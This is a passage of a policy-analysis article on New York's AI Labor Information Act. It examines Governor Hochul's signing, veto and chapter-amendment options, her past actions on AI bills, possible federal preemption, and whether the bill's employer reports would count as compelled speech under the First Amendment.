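If Hochul does nothing, the result depends on when the bill reached her. A bill becomes law without her signature if the 10 days run out while the legislature is in session. But once the legislature has adjourned for good, a bill she ignores dies, which is called a "pocket veto".

News reports give December 31 as Governor Hochul's deadline to sign or veto the bill, but she may have a little longer. She vetoed the Grieving Families Act, a bill about wrongful-death lawsuits, on January 30, 2023, after legislators passed it in June 2022. If she signed the AI bill in late January, employers would have about a month to report on 2026.

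### If she vetoes it

After a veto, the legislature could still pass the bill with a two-thirds vote of each chamber's members, or 100 votes in the Assembly and 42 in the Senate. In June, the bill received enough votes to meet that threshold in the Assembly but was four short in the Senate. Even if all 41 Senate Democrats voted to override, they would need one Republican vote. Legislators would also have to return to Albany before their session ended.

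Democrats will have more votes in January, after winning their largest Assembly majority in history and their largest Senate majority in more than a century, according to *With a Democratic supermajority, NY Legislature set to 'flex its muscles'* (King, 2026). But the new legislature can't override a veto of a bill that the old one passed. Hinchey and Bronson would have to reintroduce the bill and get it through both chambers. If Hochul vetoed it a second time, legislators could try to override her.

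Legislators rarely try to override a veto, even when they have enough votes, because they still need the governor to sign their other bills. The last override was in 2006, according to City & State's *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State* (2026). Passing a vetoed bill again doesn't always change the governor's mind. In November, Governor Hochul vetoed a bill protecting pollinator-friendly gardens for the second time and wrote that her earlier concerns still applied.

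### What a chapter amendment could change

Hochul can't edit a bill before signing it, but she can negotiate a chapter amendment, in which she signs the bill as it stands and legislators agree to pass a second bill with changes the following year. She made such deals on at least five of the bills in November's batch, Clark reported. The agreement is political, so if legislators failed to pass the second bill, the first would remain law as written.

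These amendments can change much more than a date. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, regulates companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Hochul first proposed a complete rewrite that copied a California law almost word for word, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Negotiations seemed to have stalled before legislative leaders got her to strengthen her proposal. The final deal cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

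If Hochul took the same approach here, she could propose replacing the yearly reports with a question on layoff notices, as in California's new law. Legislators would then have to decide whether to accept the change. There is no sign that she has proposed this.

More modest changes are easier to imagine. NYSDOL could make some of them itself when it writes the forms, so legislators would do better to spend their bargaining on the others:

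| Possible change | Could NYSDOL make it without an amendment? |
|---|---|
| Delay the first report beyond March 1, 2027 | No, though it could hold off on sending notices of violation |
| Raise the size threshold back to 100 employees | No |
| Count only employees in New York toward the threshold | Only as its own interpretation, which a court could reject |
| Define artificial intelligence | Yes, in the instructions |
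| Replace "in part" with "substantially" | No, but it could ask for a second, narrower count |
| Keep individual reports confidential | Probably not |
| Announce new questions before the year they cover | Yes |

Confidentiality may be the easiest of these for both sides to accept. It would ease employers' fear of disclosure and help the sponsors get honest reports. The threshold would be harder to agree on because the sponsors lowered it in April and might not want to raise it again.

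A chapter amendment might also come too late to delay the first deadline. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and signed what appears to be its amendment 98 days later, on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). If she signed the AI Labor Information Act on December 18 and its amendment took as long, the amendment would become law on March 26, more than three weeks after the first reports were due.

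Legislators can move faster. Hochul signed amendments to the Trapped at Work Act, which limits agreements that make workers pay their employer if they quit, on February 13, 2026, according to Seyfarth (2026). Legislators could also make the amendment apply from the day the original law took effect. Even so, a cautious employer wouldn't know in January whether to start collecting a year of old data for a March deadline that the amendment might remove. NYSDOL could spare employers this uncertainty by announcing that it wouldn't enforce the deadline while the amendment was pending.

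### What Hochul has done with other AI bills

Hochul has signed some AI bills, vetoed others and had one largely rewritten. In December 2025, she signed four, including the RAISE Act, and vetoed a health privacy bill, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill*.

This fall, Governor Hochul signed two bills to protect children. One, signed in October, requires companies to block harmful chatbot features for users under 18, including pretending to be a friend, according to *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026). The other, signed on November 24, bans the sale of toys with AI chatbots through 2031, with fines of up to $15,000 a day, according to *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026). Both laws respond to specific harms, such as toys that talk to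 children about sex, so they are weak evidence of how she would view a reporting requirement for employers.

The RAISE Act is a better comparison because it also makes companies disclose information to the state. But it applies to a small number of AI developers, most of which already employ people to write safety reports. The AI Labor Information Act would cover roughly 20,000 businesses, many of which employ no one who does similar work.

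Governor Hochul's two vetoes are more relevant. On November 20, she vetoed A3411-B, which the legislature had passed almost unanimously. It would have made generative AI systems warn users that their output "may be inaccurate". Hochul objected to "an inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and wrote that the bill could raise constitutional and practical problems (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). One of her concerns was that it would cover artistic work that nobody expects to be factual.

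Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against that bill, and Netflix and the Motion Picture Association had lobbied Hochul on it. Its Assembly sponsor, Clyde Vanel, thought he had worked out flexible wording with the industry. After the veto, he said he hoped to reach a compromise with Hochul the following year.

Workplace Privacy Report's *AI in the Empire State* (2026) discussed the warning bill and the AI Labor Information Act together in June as two efforts at transparency. Hochul's practical objection could apply to both. A roofing company that uses no AI would have to file under the same law as a large bank. But the reporting bill is more flexible, because NYSDOL could give the roofer a form with one box to tick. Her concern about artistic work has no obvious equivalent here, because employers would be reporting data such as layoff counts.

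The other vetoed bill, the New York Health Information Privacy Act, would have restricted what companies do with people's health data. Organizations that opposed it had called it unworkable, Troutman Pepper Locke noted. Critics of the AI Labor Information Act say much the same, and their complaint is reasonable when it concerns the bill's undefined terms and first deadline. A chapter amendment could fix both problems, but it couldn't make it much easier to tell how many jobs AI has eliminated. If Hochul decided that this difficulty was the main obstacle, she would have more reason to veto the bill than to amend it.

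Hochul has also shown that she wants some of this information by having NYSDOL add the technology question to New York's layoff notices. That question has produced nothing, so she might sign the bill, or she might conclude that employers don't give useful answers.

She could also act without the legislature, as she did on data centers. Legislators passed a one-year moratorium on building new ones in June, and in July she issued a somewhat different version by executive order. By November 23, she still hadn't acted on their bill, Campbell reported. On jobs, she could have NYSDOL improve the layoff form or run a voluntary survey, but she would probably need a new law to make every covered business report each year or pay a fine.

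### Could federal law override it?

The Business Council argued that federal law would soon override New York's bill. That could happen, but no such law appears to exist yet, and most of the federal proposals target AI developers.

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. An executive order can't override a state law by itself. Only the Constitution, a treaty, an act of Congress or a regulation authorized by Congress can do that. Trump therefore told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. He also directed officials to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws, as far as federal law allowed.

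The order's instructions on disclosure could apply to New York's bill. The Commerce Department's list was to include state laws that might require AI "developers or deployers" to disclose or report information in a way that violates the Constitution. A deployer is a company that uses AI, such as an Albany insurer with a claims chatbot. This part of the order would cover the bill only if its reporting requirement were unconstitutional, which a court would have to decide.

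Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. It's debatable whether the commission has the authority to do this. Even if it does, a standard for what AI companies disclose about their models would be unlikely to conflict with New York's bill, which covers what employers report about jobs.

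Trump's order didn't stop Hochul from signing the RAISE Act eight days later, even though that act was much closer to the order's main target than this bill is. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* placed the signing amid the debate over whether Washington or the states should govern AI.

Congress could do more than the president, and members of both chambers have drafted bills that would override state laws. The House draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would block state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described it as one of a growing number of proposed frameworks. The House draft probably wouldn't block New York's reporting bill, because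 that bill concerns how businesses use AI and what happens to their staff, though the RAISE Act would be an obvious target. AI developers would have to file reports too, but as employers, just as a hotel with 60 employees would.

The same House draft would make employers explain AI's role in mass layoffs, so its sponsors don't seem to object to this kind of reporting. Federal and state reporting rules can also coexist, as the federal and New York WARN laws do.

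Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe AI models and would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The effect on New York would depend on what the final text counts as an AI law. Employers could stop filing reports if it covered every state law that mentions AI, but nothing would change for them if it covered only safety rules for AI models.

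With the current Congress ending in January, employers can't count on it to spare them the first report.

### Is a required report compelled speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and businesses speak. The accuracy-warning bill would have made AI companies show the state's message to their users. The AI Labor Information Act would instead make companies answer questions from a state agency, a kind of requirement that courts have usually found easier to accept.

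The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). North Carolina had required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors how much of the money they collected went to charity. The Court struck down that rule even though the information was true, but added that the state could itself publish the financial forms it made fundraisers file. Similarly, under New York's bill, companies would file reports and NYSDOL would publish a summary.

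In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court in Washington rejected an investment firm's claim that it shouldn't have to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission what it owned. The court gave weight to the fact that the firm had to disclose this to the commission rather than to the public. It didn't decide whether publishing the firm's information would be constitutional.

States can sometimes require public statements too. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can make advertisers include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the rule is reasonable and not too burdensome. In October 2025, a federal judge in Manhattan relied on that case to dismiss a challenge to another New York law, which makes retailers tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Hochul's constitutional doubts about the accuracy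 warning may have been justified, but no court has ruled on them.

Those decisions are existing law, but only the Supreme Court's decisions bind every court that might hear a case about New York's bill. Nobody can be sure how a court would apply these decisions to a report on AI and jobs.

An employer's best argument would probably be that the number it would have to report isn't a fact. A company knows that it laid off 18 people, but whether AI was part of the reason can be a matter of opinion. The employer could say that the state was forcing it to blame AI in a political debate about AI. It could cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court in California considered a law that made large social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court found that the law probably violated the First Amendment, even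 though the reports went to the state attorney general. That ruling doesn't bind courts in New York.

New York could answer that employers already make judgments like this for the government. Federal safety rules require many of them to record injuries and decide whether each one was related to work. If a warehouse worker has a bad back, for example, the employer may have to decide whether the cause was lifting boxes or playing tennis. Deciding whether software contributed to a layoff is a similar judgment, though often a harder one, and it seems much less like taking a political position than defining hate speech does.

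The state's argument seems stronger, at least for the staffing estimates. It would be stronger still if the reports were confidential, because only NYSDOL would see them. Under the current text, a company whose report reached a newspaper could argue that the state had in effect made it speak to the public.

A court that found a problem might strike down only part of the law. For example, it could block the required descriptions of AI oversight and risk reduction but let NYSDOL keep collecting the job counts. The bill has no clause preserving the rest of the law if a court strikes down one part, but New York courts can preserve it anyway when they think the legislature would have wanted that.
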